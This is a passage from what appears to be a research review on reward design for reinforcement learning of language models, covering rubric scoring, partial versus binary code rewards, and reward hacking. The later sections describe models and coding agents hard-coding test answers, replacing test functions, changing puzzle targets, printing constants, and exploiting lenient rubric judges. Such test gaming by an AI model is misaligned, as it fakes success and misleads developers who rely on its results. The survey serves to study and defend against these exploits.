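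- *Accounting for prerequisites.* A response may earn credit for a later step although it failed the step on which that one depends. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and uses it to calculate the reward.
- *Training on some criteria at a time.* When criteria vary independently, their average varies less than each of them does. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that this weakens the signal, and alternates between groups of criteria. The loss should matter less under GRPO, which rescales the rewards anyway.

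*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, still uses the plain weighted fraction to train the part of the system that questions patients.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with item response theory, a method for scoring exams in which questions differ in difficulty. Their version, Rubric Response Theory, assumes that each response has a single underlying quality z. The probability that it meets criterion j is

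probability of meeting criterion j = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts together, given a normal prior on quality centred on zero.

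Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Each has a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a variance of 1. A response that meets only the easy and medium criteria gets a reward of about 0.34, while one that meets only the medium and hard criteria gets about 0.25. An equally weighted sum would give both 0.67. The model gives the second response a lower reward because a good response rarely misses an easy criterion.

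A separate network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion. It keeps learning from new verdicts during training because criteria become easier as the model improves.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The untrained model met 71.0% of the criteria on average. Ordinary GRPO with a weighted sum raised this to 73.4%, and Rubric Response Theory raised it to 75.1%. On the medical and science rubrics, its lead over the weighted sum was largest on criteria the untrained model often missed.

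The gain did not carry over to other models. With Qwen3.5-2B, the new method did 0.2 points worse than ordinary GRPO, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it did 0.1 points better. Each result comes from one training run, so chance could account for part of the 1.7 points. The method also assumes that all criteria measure the same underlying quality, which is doubtful when a rubric has criteria for both completeness and brevity.

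A firmer benefit may be shorter judging and training times. Once the model has estimated the difficulty of each criterion, it can pick those that should reveal most about the current responses, as an adaptive exam picks its next question. It can skip a criterion that every response will probably meet. With half the criterion judgments, the average score was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them. Judging took about half as long on the medical and science rubrics, and each training step took 24% to 29% less time. When ordinary GRPO used a random half of the criteria, its score fell by 2.3 points.

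### Rubrics for questions with a checkable answer

When a question has a known answer, developers can reward the model for giving it, so a rubric has to improve on a reward that is already reliable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics can do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, and questions on subjects such as geometry, charts and visual puzzles.

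Their rubrics combine two kinds of grading. For a criterion with an exact target, such as a time or an option letter, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The model never sees the target, so it can't copy the answer from there. For a criterion that requires interpretation, a judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In the data used to train the grading model, programs checked about 61% of the criteria.

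Some programs also give graded scores, which can bunch together. For example, a transcription with one mistake and one with ten may both score above 0.9. Yu and colleagues therefore spread out each criterion's scores within a group before adding the criteria together. If every response scores above a set threshold, the worst gets 0.5 and the best gets 1. GRPO would do something similar if there were only one criterion, but when several are added together, a criterion with bunched scores would have little influence without this step.

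The rubric also divides criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward drops to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Suppose the final answer is essential with a weight of 3, and two additional criteria about reading a chart have weights of 2 and 1. A response that reads the chart perfectly but gives the wrong answer earns 0 under this rule, whereas a plain sum would give it 3 points, the same as a correct answer alone.

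The table gives average scores across 15 visual benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before training.

| Source of training questions | Reward for the final answer only | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The rubric added 0.8 to 1.7 points, less than the final-answer reward had already added. For each run, Yu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks. Choosing checkpoints this way probably raises all the scores somewhat, but they did so for both rewards.

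The rubric makes a difference when several responses are correct, because it can favour those that also read the image properly, while a final-answer reward gives them all the same reward. This may help explain why scores often levelled off or fell during training with the final-answer reward but usually kept rising for longer with the rubric. The gain probably does not come from rewarding near misses, because if the final answer is an essential criterion and every response gets it plainly wrong, all the rewards are 0 under either method.

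### Finer scores or better information

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists preserving partial credit among its design principles. A test of how much partial credit matters would keep the criteria the same and change only the number of possible scores.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the closest experiment, which trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria and varied how the reward combined them. Three versions of the reward used criteria rewritten as broader descriptions of a good answer. The scores measure how well the trained model met HealthBench's own rubrics, averaged over three runs. The untrained model scored 26.6.

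| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the original criteria | 32.1 |
| One rating from 1 to 10, using the original criteria | 34.9 |
| One rewritten description, pass or fail | 33.5 |
| Two to five rewritten descriptions, each pass or fail | 35.0 |
| Two to five rewritten descriptions, each with four levels | 35.1 |

The third reward is binary, and about two thirds of its groups had zero variance. It still did slightly better than the weighted sum, which has far more levels. Splitting the single description into two to five added 1.5 points. Having fewer ties may explain the gain, but it is about as large as the variation between runs. Grading each description on four levels instead of two added almost nothing.

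Yazdani and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In two of their runs, they kept the new reward formula but estimated each criterion's difficulty only from how often responses met it, and gave every criterion the same discrimination. This formula can give different rewards to responses that would tie under a sum, but the model scored at most 0.2 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. The larger gain appeared only when a network also used the text of the criteria to estimate their difficulty and discrimination.

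In these experiments, most of the measurable gain came from better information about what makes a response good. A rubric may still need several levels when full success is very rare, as in the programming puzzles where the model never began to learn from a binary reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) directly compares a graded rubric reward with a binary one on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. However, it resamples zero-variance groups only for the graded reward, so it can't isolate the effect of the number of reward levels either.

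## What teams report from full training runs

Developers often publish a technical report with a new model, describing its training data, rewards and results. These reports can cover larger models than most controlled experiments do. For example, Mistral compared two code rewards on a model with 24 billion parameters, while the largest models in Li and colleagues' comparison had 7 billion.

A report usually describes one expensive run that combines many changes. In *MiMo* (2025), the Chinese company Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, from 52.3% to 57.8%. The team introduced a new code reward, but it also removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, discarded groups of answers that provided no training signal, and changed how often easy problems came up. The final score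 therefore doesn't show how much the new reward contributed. Developers also choose which side experiments to publish, and they often leave out ideas that failed.

### Mistral's proportional reward

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, lists partial credit for code among the approaches that did not work. The standard reward was nearly binary. A response in the wrong format earned 0, a response in the right format earned 0.1, and a program that passed all of 20 randomly chosen tests earned another 0.9. The reward also included small adjustments for length and language. Training discarded groups of responses that all earned the same reward, which were common on hard contest problems.

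The researchers tried to waste less data by making the reward proportional to the share of tests passed. They trained the 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with each reward. The run with the proportional reward discarded a third as much data and was faster, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench and its answers grew longer more slowly.

The two runs made the same number of updates but used different amounts of compute. Suppose the binary run discarded 60% of its groups and the proportional run 20%. To fill one batch, the binary run would need to generate 2.5 batches of answers and the proportional run only 1.25. Given the same amount of compute, the proportional run could have trained for more steps, which might have narrowed the gap.

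The slower growth in length could have contributed to the lower score. When Mistral's researchers varied the weights of a trained model, its average reward rose with the logarithm of its answer length. But the slower growth could also be just another sign that the model was learning less.

The researchers suggest that pass rates may encourage incorrect solutions and may depend too much on minor differences between programs. GRPO's tendency to magnify small differences is a less likely explanation here, because Mistral's version divides by the standard deviation of a whole batch instead of a single group. If three programs pass 16 of 20 tests and a fourth passes 17, a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.3 would give the fourth an advantage of about +0.13, whereas the usual division by the group's standard deviation would give +1.73.

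### Xiaomi's strict and soft schemes

Xiaomi's researchers wanted their model to learn from problems it could not yet solve completely, so they based their code reward on the subtasks of the International Olympiad in Informatics. They had several models attempt each problem, measured how often each test was passed, and sorted the tests into groups by difficulty. Each group is worth a set number of points, which the model can earn under one of two schemes:

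- Under the strict scheme, a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and in all easier groups.
- Under the soft scheme, the tests in a group share its points equally, and a program earns the points for each test it passes.

In this invented example, a problem's five easy tests are together worth 0.2, its three medium tests 0.3 and its two hard tests 0.5. None of the three programs below passes every test, so a binary reward would give them all 0.

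| Program | Easy tests passed | Medium tests passed | Hard tests passed | Pass rate | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

Programs A and B have the same pass rate, but B scores higher under the strict scheme and A scores higher under the soft one. Program C fails a single easy test, so it gets almost full marks under the soft scheme and nothing under the strict one. The strict scheme is harsher than the olympiad's own rule, which would give C 0.8 if the groups were three separate subtasks.

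Xiaomi groups together tests that models pass about equally often, regardless of why, whereas olympiad subtasks are easier versions of the problem. A program might pass all the easy tests just by handling small inputs.

Xiaomi compared both schemes with a baseline that ignores test difficulty, but published the results only as a graph and did not say which scheme did better. Li and colleagues imitated the MiMo reward and found that their version did no better than a binary reward.

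### X-Coder and DeepCoder made opposite choices

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models for contest programming on problems, solutions and tests written by other language models. The reward is −2 if the program is missing or does not compile, 0 if it compiles but passes no tests, and otherwise 5 times its pass rate. They chose this reward because they expected it to give denser feedback and faster learning than an all-or-nothing one.

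They cite two papers for this but report no comparison of their own. One is on SWE-RL, which rewards text similarity, and the other is on process rewards, so neither covers a reward that closely resembles a pass rate.

A better argument for their choice is that some of their tests were wrong. To find the expected output of each test, they ran several candidate solutions and took the most common result. With eight solutions, this gave the right output for 94.7% of tests on problems where they could check it. If a problem had 20 such tests with independent errors, all 20 would be right only about a third of the time. A correct program would then usually fail at least one test and earn 0 under a binary reward, even though it would pass about 95% of tests on average.

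Most errors in test outputs seem to share a cause. Wu and colleagues checked 150 of their synthetic problems by hand and found that 87.3% had correct test outputs. A single fault, which a simple filter could remove, caused most of the rest. They also point out that all eight programs in a group are scored on the same tests, so errors that lower every score equally cancel out, though errors that favour some wrong programs do not.

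Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built DeepCoder-14B-Preview in 2025, also found that flawed or missing tests gave misleading rewards and made training unstable, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. Their reward is binary. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, a program has to pass all the tests, or the 15 hardest if there are many, to earn the reward.

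The stated reason for this rule is to prevent reward hacking. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that it stops the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. Neither that article nor Agentica's model card, *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, describes a run with partial credit, so neither shows that the rule had this effect.

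Teams that used partial credit report mixed evidence on whether models exploit it. Wu and colleagues inspected 700 programs written by their trained model, X-Coder, and found that 60 contained a trick, usually hard-coded answers to the sample inputs. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test. Xiaomi's researchers saw their MiMo base model exploit the reward for maths problems but found the test-based code reward much harder to exploit. In *Agnostics* (2025), models learned to abuse a flat reward of 0.2 for wrong programs that ran without crashing. These results don't show how often X-Coder or MiMo would have cheated under a binary reward.

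X-Coder's reward may also have affected what the model did as it neared its token limit. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model used up its limit without producing a program on about 22 of 268 LiveCodeBench problems. Afterwards, this happened on about 12, while the number of programs with syntax errors rose from none to about 8. One possible reason is that a rough program can earn partial credit, while submitting nothing always incurs a 2-point penalty.

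DeepCoder's developers also reduced wasted data by removing problems of unsuitable difficulty before training, which leaves fewer zero-variance groups. Xiaomi kept discarding such groups during training but reorganised its system so that processors were idle less, which made training 2.29 times as fast. These methods are alternatives to partial credit that save computing time without changing what the model learns to aim for.

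### Gains that cannot be compared

The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench v5 problems each model solved before and after reinforcement learning. Differences between the models' results may not be due to their rewards.

| Model | Code reward | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium | Binary | 29.1 | 59.4 | 30.3 |
| Magistral Small | Binary | 52.2 | 55.8 | 3.6 |
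| DeepCoder-14B | Binary | 53.0 | 57.9 | 4.9 |
| MiMo-7B | Groups by difficulty | 52.3 | 57.8 | 5.5 |
| X-Coder-7B | Pass rate | 60.3 | 62.9 | 2.6 |
| X-Coder-14B | Pass rate | 64.2 | 67.5 | 3.3 |

Final scores and gains don't reliably show whether pass rates or binary rewards work better, because a model's starting point can matter far more than the reward. X-Coder-14B, trained with pass rates, has the highest final score, but DeepCoder, trained with a binary reward, gained more than either X-Coder model. The two Magistral models had the same code reward, yet one gained more than eight times as much as the other. Magistral Medium had seen no worked examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning, while Magistral Small had already learned from Medium's solutions.

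Only Mistral's side experiment isolates the effect of the reward and gives a numerical result. Its result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that pass rates help early in training but do not lead to a better final model. Since Mistral used a larger model and its own data, the finding is less likely to be specific to small models. But Mistral describes only one comparison, and a gap of 2% could be due to chance.

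It is unclear from these reports whether partial credit helps on problems that a model never solves at first. Sun and colleagues found the largest benefit on such problems in their puzzle experiments. Xiaomi designed its reward for them but did not report their results separately. It is also unclear whether partial credit makes up for faulty tests, because Wu and colleagues did not train a model on the same tests with a binary reward.

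### Rewards in recent models

Developers had not settled on one code reward by 2026. *RefineRL* (2026) uses a partial-credit reward that depends on the order of the tests:

reward = (number of tests passed before the first failure / total number of tests)²

A program that fails only the ninth of ten tests passes eight before its first failure and earns 0.8² = 0.64. One that fails only the third earns 0.2² = 0.04, although both have a pass rate of 0.9. Squaring makes later tests add more to the reward than early ones. This discourages programs that pass only the easy tests, provided that the harder tests come last.

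For Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, a 30-billion-parameter model, Ficek and colleagues used a binary reward for both whole problems and subtasks. When the prompt asks for a subtask, a program that solves it earns the full reward. The model can learn from easier versions of a problem this way, and a program that fails the task in its prompt still earns nothing.

Training on worked solutions raised the model's score on the 2025 olympiad from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning added only 1.8 points. On problems from the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 47.3% to 51.0%.

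Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gains were small partly because the model was already strong and partly because the reward was sparse. Groups whose answers all earned the same reward gave no signal, and a single reward had to cover answers of up to 255,000 tokens. A pass rate could help with the uniform groups but not with the long answers, because it also arrives only at the end. The run was also short. The model the researchers selected, from step 39, had been trained on 2,496 prompts, fewer than the 2,847 problems in the training set.

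The same team did use partial scores after training. Their system writes many programs, submits ten, and uses the results to guide the next round. The olympiad returns a score for each subtask, and over five rounds Nemotron-3-Nano-CC's average total rose from 360.6 to 468.2 out of 600. On the collegiate contest, which returns only pass or fail, the average rose from 8.6 to 9.4 problems out of 12 and levelled off sooner. Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail results give the system less information, although it also had less room to improve on that contest.

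Some teams use graded rewards for longer software projects and for work that no program can check. The reward for Kimi K2.7 Code uses a pass rate, DeepSeek allows half marks for proofs, and the medical model KMed-31B is graded with a weighted rubric. A binary reward is harder to define for a conversation with a patient than for a contest program, because there may be no single point at which the answer becomes fully correct.

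## How models exploit test-based rewards

A model can exploit a test-based reward in two ways. It can write a program that collects partial credit without attempting the problem, for example by printing a constant. It can also get full marks without solving the problem, by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests. The first exploit works only if programs that fail some tests can still get partial credit, but the second also works under a binary reward.

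### A safe 0.2 for a wrong answer

*Agnostics* describes a method for training models to write less common programming languages. The method normally uses a binary reward, but in one experiment the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua and gave a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved completely.

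| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| 0.2 for a wrong answer, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| 0.2 for a wrong answer, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

During training, the reward from wrong programs rose faster than the reward from correct ones. The answers the researchers inspected often contained a program labeled a "draft" that ignored the problem, for instance by just printing "0". The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The loss of 9 to 11 points on Codeforces problems is clearer than the result on LiveCodeBench, where two other binary runs with the same group size and temperature scored only 19.87 and 21.58.

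The incentive depends on how likely an honest attempt is to succeed. Call that probability p, and suppose that half of the failed honest attempts still run and earn 0.2:

average reward for an honest attempt = p + (1 − p) × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 + 0.9p

This is more than a safe 0.2 only if p is above about 11%. Before training, the model solved about 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, so p was probably below the threshold for many of them.

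More generally, if the safe reward is c and a share f of failed honest attempts also earn it, then

threshold for p = c(1 − f) / (1 − cf)

| Share of failed honest attempts that earn the safe reward | Threshold if c = 0.2 | Threshold if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| Half | 11% | 43% |
| Nine in ten | 2% | 13% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

A reward that the model can reliably get without solving the problem doesn't discourage it from trying if every honest attempt earns that reward too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and 3.0 for passing the tests on LeetCode problems. The small reward for compiling did no visible harm, perhaps because most failed attempts probably compile too.

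GRPO's rescaling can make a safe reward affect training more than these averages suggest. If three of four programs crash and the fourth prints "0" for a reward of only 0.02, the update reinforces the fourth as strongly as it would a full solution in its place.

### Credit for printing anything

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, offer a much larger safe reward. Their score for a program's behaviour rises in stages:

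- 0.2 if its syntax is valid
- 0.4 if it also runs without an error
- 0.6 if it also prints anything
- 0.6 + 0.4 × pass rate if it passes any tests

The reward includes a printing stage because about a quarter of the failed programs in the paper's benchmark printed nothing. But a program that only prints "0" earns 0.6, and a full solution earns just 0.4 more. Suppose half of the failed honest attempts print something and earn 0.6, while the rest have invalid syntax and earn nothing. An honest attempt then earns more on average than printing "0" only if its chance of success is above 43%. On the same benchmark, a model five times as large as the trained one solved only 14% of the problems.

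The total reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score. A program that prints "0" is perfectly secure, so its total is 0.76 out of 1. The threshold stays at 43% if the honest attempts are secure too.

Sijwali and Saha did not report that their model exploited this. In a pilot evaluation on 20 prompts, their best reinforcement learning run raised the share of programs with valid syntax from 45% to 60%, while two other runs lowered it to 15% and 25%. A model that had learned to print constants would have produced valid syntax almost every time.

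### Constant answers to yes-or-no problems

A plain pass rate gives no reward for merely running or printing output, but a program that always prints the same answer can still score high when a problem has only two possible answers. Suppose the correct output is "No" in seven of ten tests. A program that always prints "No" gets 0.7 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary reward. Under the binary reward, an honest attempt with any chance of success therefore scores higher on average. Under the pass-rate reward, if failed honest attempts pass half the tests on average, an honest attempt must succeed more than 40% of the time to score higher on average than always printing "No". If the correct output is "No" in nine of the ten tests, it must succeed more than 80% of the time.

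Constant programs were rare in the one model trained on pass rates for which researchers have counted them. Wu and colleagues found four constant or similarly degenerate outputs among 700 programs from X-Coder. The X-Coder models solve more than half of the benchmark's problems, so a constant program would seldom have earned more reward than a real attempt.

### Cheating for full marks under a binary reward

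*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file, and it earns a binary reward if the test passes. It can therefore earn the reward by making the test always pass or by changing the target. The researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

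Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 61% of puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of those answers without being asked to. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles by overriding the test. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated, so the same data and reward affected the two models very differently.

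In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, the model learned to cheat without being shown examples of cheating. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace that function by defining another with the same name. Before training, Qwen3-4B did this in fewer than 0.1% of answers. In an early version of the experiment, the model learned to exploit the loophole within about 100 updates in every run without countermeasures, and the trained models exploited it on about 79% of test problems.

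Wrong programs can also pass unmodified tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 solutions to software tasks that developers had kept as training data because they passed every test. A language model review classified 6.9% as wrong, and other model reviews gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%. One solution checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned the answers from a table in its own code.

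Rajan also asked models to cheat on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix on 22% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. Some of these differences may be harmless. They involved behaviour specified in the task description on only 8% of the tasks for Sonnet 4 and 22% for Sonnet 5.5.

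### Cheating by finished agents

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how often finished coding agents cheat when they can see and edit most of the tests. It used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Nine were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems (%) | Heuristic solutions, 145 clear problems (%) | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems (%) |
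|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 44 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1 | 20.7 | 33 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 22 |

A heuristic solution works for some inputs but does not solve the general problem. One written by Claude Code used exhaustive search on small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, on the grounds that most large tests probably expected 0. Gabor and colleagues count such solutions as misaligned behaviour but not clear reward hacking. The experiment tested agents from 2025 without training them, so it can't show which reward encouraged the behaviour.

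In the three cases where Claude Code hard-coded answers to a clear problem, it covered only a few of the tests. Most of these programs failed even some of the visible tests, so they would have earned a reward only under a partial-credit scheme.

### The one direct comparison

Wong and colleagues trained models on the LeetCode loophole with two kinds of reward, one all-or-nothing and the other proportional to the tests passed. Cheating emerged slightly later under the proportional reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cheating eventually reached a similar level under both.

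The incentives suggest this, because a model that replaces the tests gets full marks under either rule. When cheating began to rise sharply, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With 3.0 points for passing, an honest attempt therefore averaged about 1.05 points under the all-or-nothing reward. Under the proportional reward, it would average about 2.0 if failed programs passed half the tests. Partial credit narrows the gap between an honest attempt and a faked pass, which gets 3.0, but does not close it.

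The comparison covers only this exploit. No experiment has measured how much more often models hard-code some of the answers under a pass-rate reward than under a binary one, although partial credit should matter more for that kind of exploit.

Two of Wong and colleagues' runs with partial credit failed in another way, with the model's answers suddenly growing until they reached the length limit. This happened even though one of the runs had no loophole to exploit. The researchers think the main cause was that long, broken answers sometimes had higher advantages than partly correct ones. They did not see this with the binary reward.

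### What the defences cost

Hidden tests, which the model can't see, make hard-coding much less effective, as seen in the X-Coder programs with tricks. But a program that always returns the same answer scores as well on hidden tests as on visible ones if both have the same mix of correct answers, and three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests.

Hidden tests also catch honest mistakes. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Ten were hard-coded or heuristic, and the other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test, so it would lose all its reward under a binary rule but only a little under a pass rate.

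Adding tests can make matters worse if the new tests are wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests penalise the right behaviour when they reject correct programs and reinforce the wrong behaviour when they accept incorrect ones. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests rejected the official fix. Running each new test on a known correct solution, if one exists, catches this kind of error.

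Developers can also put tests into all-or-nothing groups, as in MiMo's strict scheme. In the problem with seven "No" tests and three "Yes" tests, the constant program would earn no credit if the tests were split into three groups with one "Yes" test each. Grouping by difficulty doesn't guarantee such a mix, and the brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests could still earn credit for the groups with small inputs.

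Grouping tests makes the reward coarser. With three equally weighted groups, the score has four possible values instead of eleven, and a program that fails one test in each group gets 0 despite a pass rate of 0.7. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) tested a related reward based on the largest of several nested sets of tests that a program passed. The signal was smoother than under a binary reward, but the final solve rate was no higher.

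Another option is to pay partial credit only to programs that meet a condition. For example, a developer could require a program to beat the best constant answer. If that constant has a pass rate of b, the reward could be

reward = (pass rate − b) / (1 − b), or 0 if this is negative

With b = 0.7, the constant program gets a reward of 0 and a program that passes eight of ten tests gets 0.33. But a genuine attempt that passes seven or fewer also gets 0, so more groups would have zero reward variance.

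Wang and colleagues' difficulty weights could discourage constant answers without a fixed cut-off, although they designed the weights for another purpose. If nearly every program prints "No", the tests whose correct answer is "No" become easy and receive less weight. In the ten-test example, the share of the total weight earned by always printing "No" would fall from 70% to about 12%.

None of these defences stops a program that can replace its tests. The tests have to run where the program can't change them, or the developer has to detect the change. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25 to 0.75 from the reward when the model tampered with the files, which a simple file comparison can detect. This kept cheating below 20% while the share of puzzles the model really solved continued to rise. Telling the model not to modify the tests also reduced cheating, but with a stricter wording the model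 stopped solving puzzles altogether. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, with no change to the reward.

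## How models exploit rubric rewards

A rubric reward can rise without the responses getting better, either because the judge credits criteria that the responses don't meet or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A stronger judge greatly reduced the undeserved credit, but the problem of omissions from the rubric remained.

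### Credit for criteria the response does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each set, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training, applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

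The researchers compared versions of the model 25 training steps apart. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it in the later version's response but not in the earlier version's.

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits five equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects two of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion counts as exploited only if every panel member rejects it, so the measure is conservative.

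| Domain | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Larger models had the same problem. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rise during training is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level, because a weak judge makes many mistakes even before training. Suppose a response meets 30 of 100 medical criteria. At GPT-4o-mini's measured error rates, the judge would miss about 7 of those 30 and wrongly credit about 10 of the other 70, so nearly a third of its credits would be wrong. Some new credits may also appear because the judge gives different verdicts on similar responses.

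HealthBench scores, which a different judge assigned, followed the same pattern. The medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level.

### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The examples below are invented and use the earlier rubric about a dose of sodium bicarbonate.

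| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-met compound criterion | 36% | Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Recommends 150 mEq but gives no time |
| Implied content counted as stated | 35% | Explains why the first dose is partial | Recommends a partial dose and a repeat blood test, with no reason |
| Loose topical match | 29% | Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Says that bicarbonate treatment needs careful monitoring |

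The first mistake was the most common, even though the judge was instructed to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both and changed little during training. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

### Deleting the evidence

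Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could satisfy the criterion, leaving general statements in place. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also made versions with only general statements removed. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

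| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The deletion lowered the share of credits that survived by only 11 percentage points with the first judge and 25 with the second. The test used only criteria that a judge had already accepted, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini credits 82% of all missing content. The judge may have accepted some of them wrongly, in which case there was little to delete.

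In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

Wrongly awarding credit for a single rubric item can reverse the update for a response. Suppose four responses score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, for an average of 0.475. If one of the 0.5 scores includes 0.2 for content the response doesn't contain, that response should have scored 0.3 and the average should have been 0.425. The update makes the response slightly more likely when it should have made the response less likely.

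### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response normally and another looks for a planted feature:

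reward = normal score + 0.5 if the response has the planted feature

The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on medical conversations from HealthBench and on instruction following from VerInstruct. They considered exploitation to have started once the reward had diverged from the normal score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

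The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use the blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, possibly because such responses were too rare for training to reinforce.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
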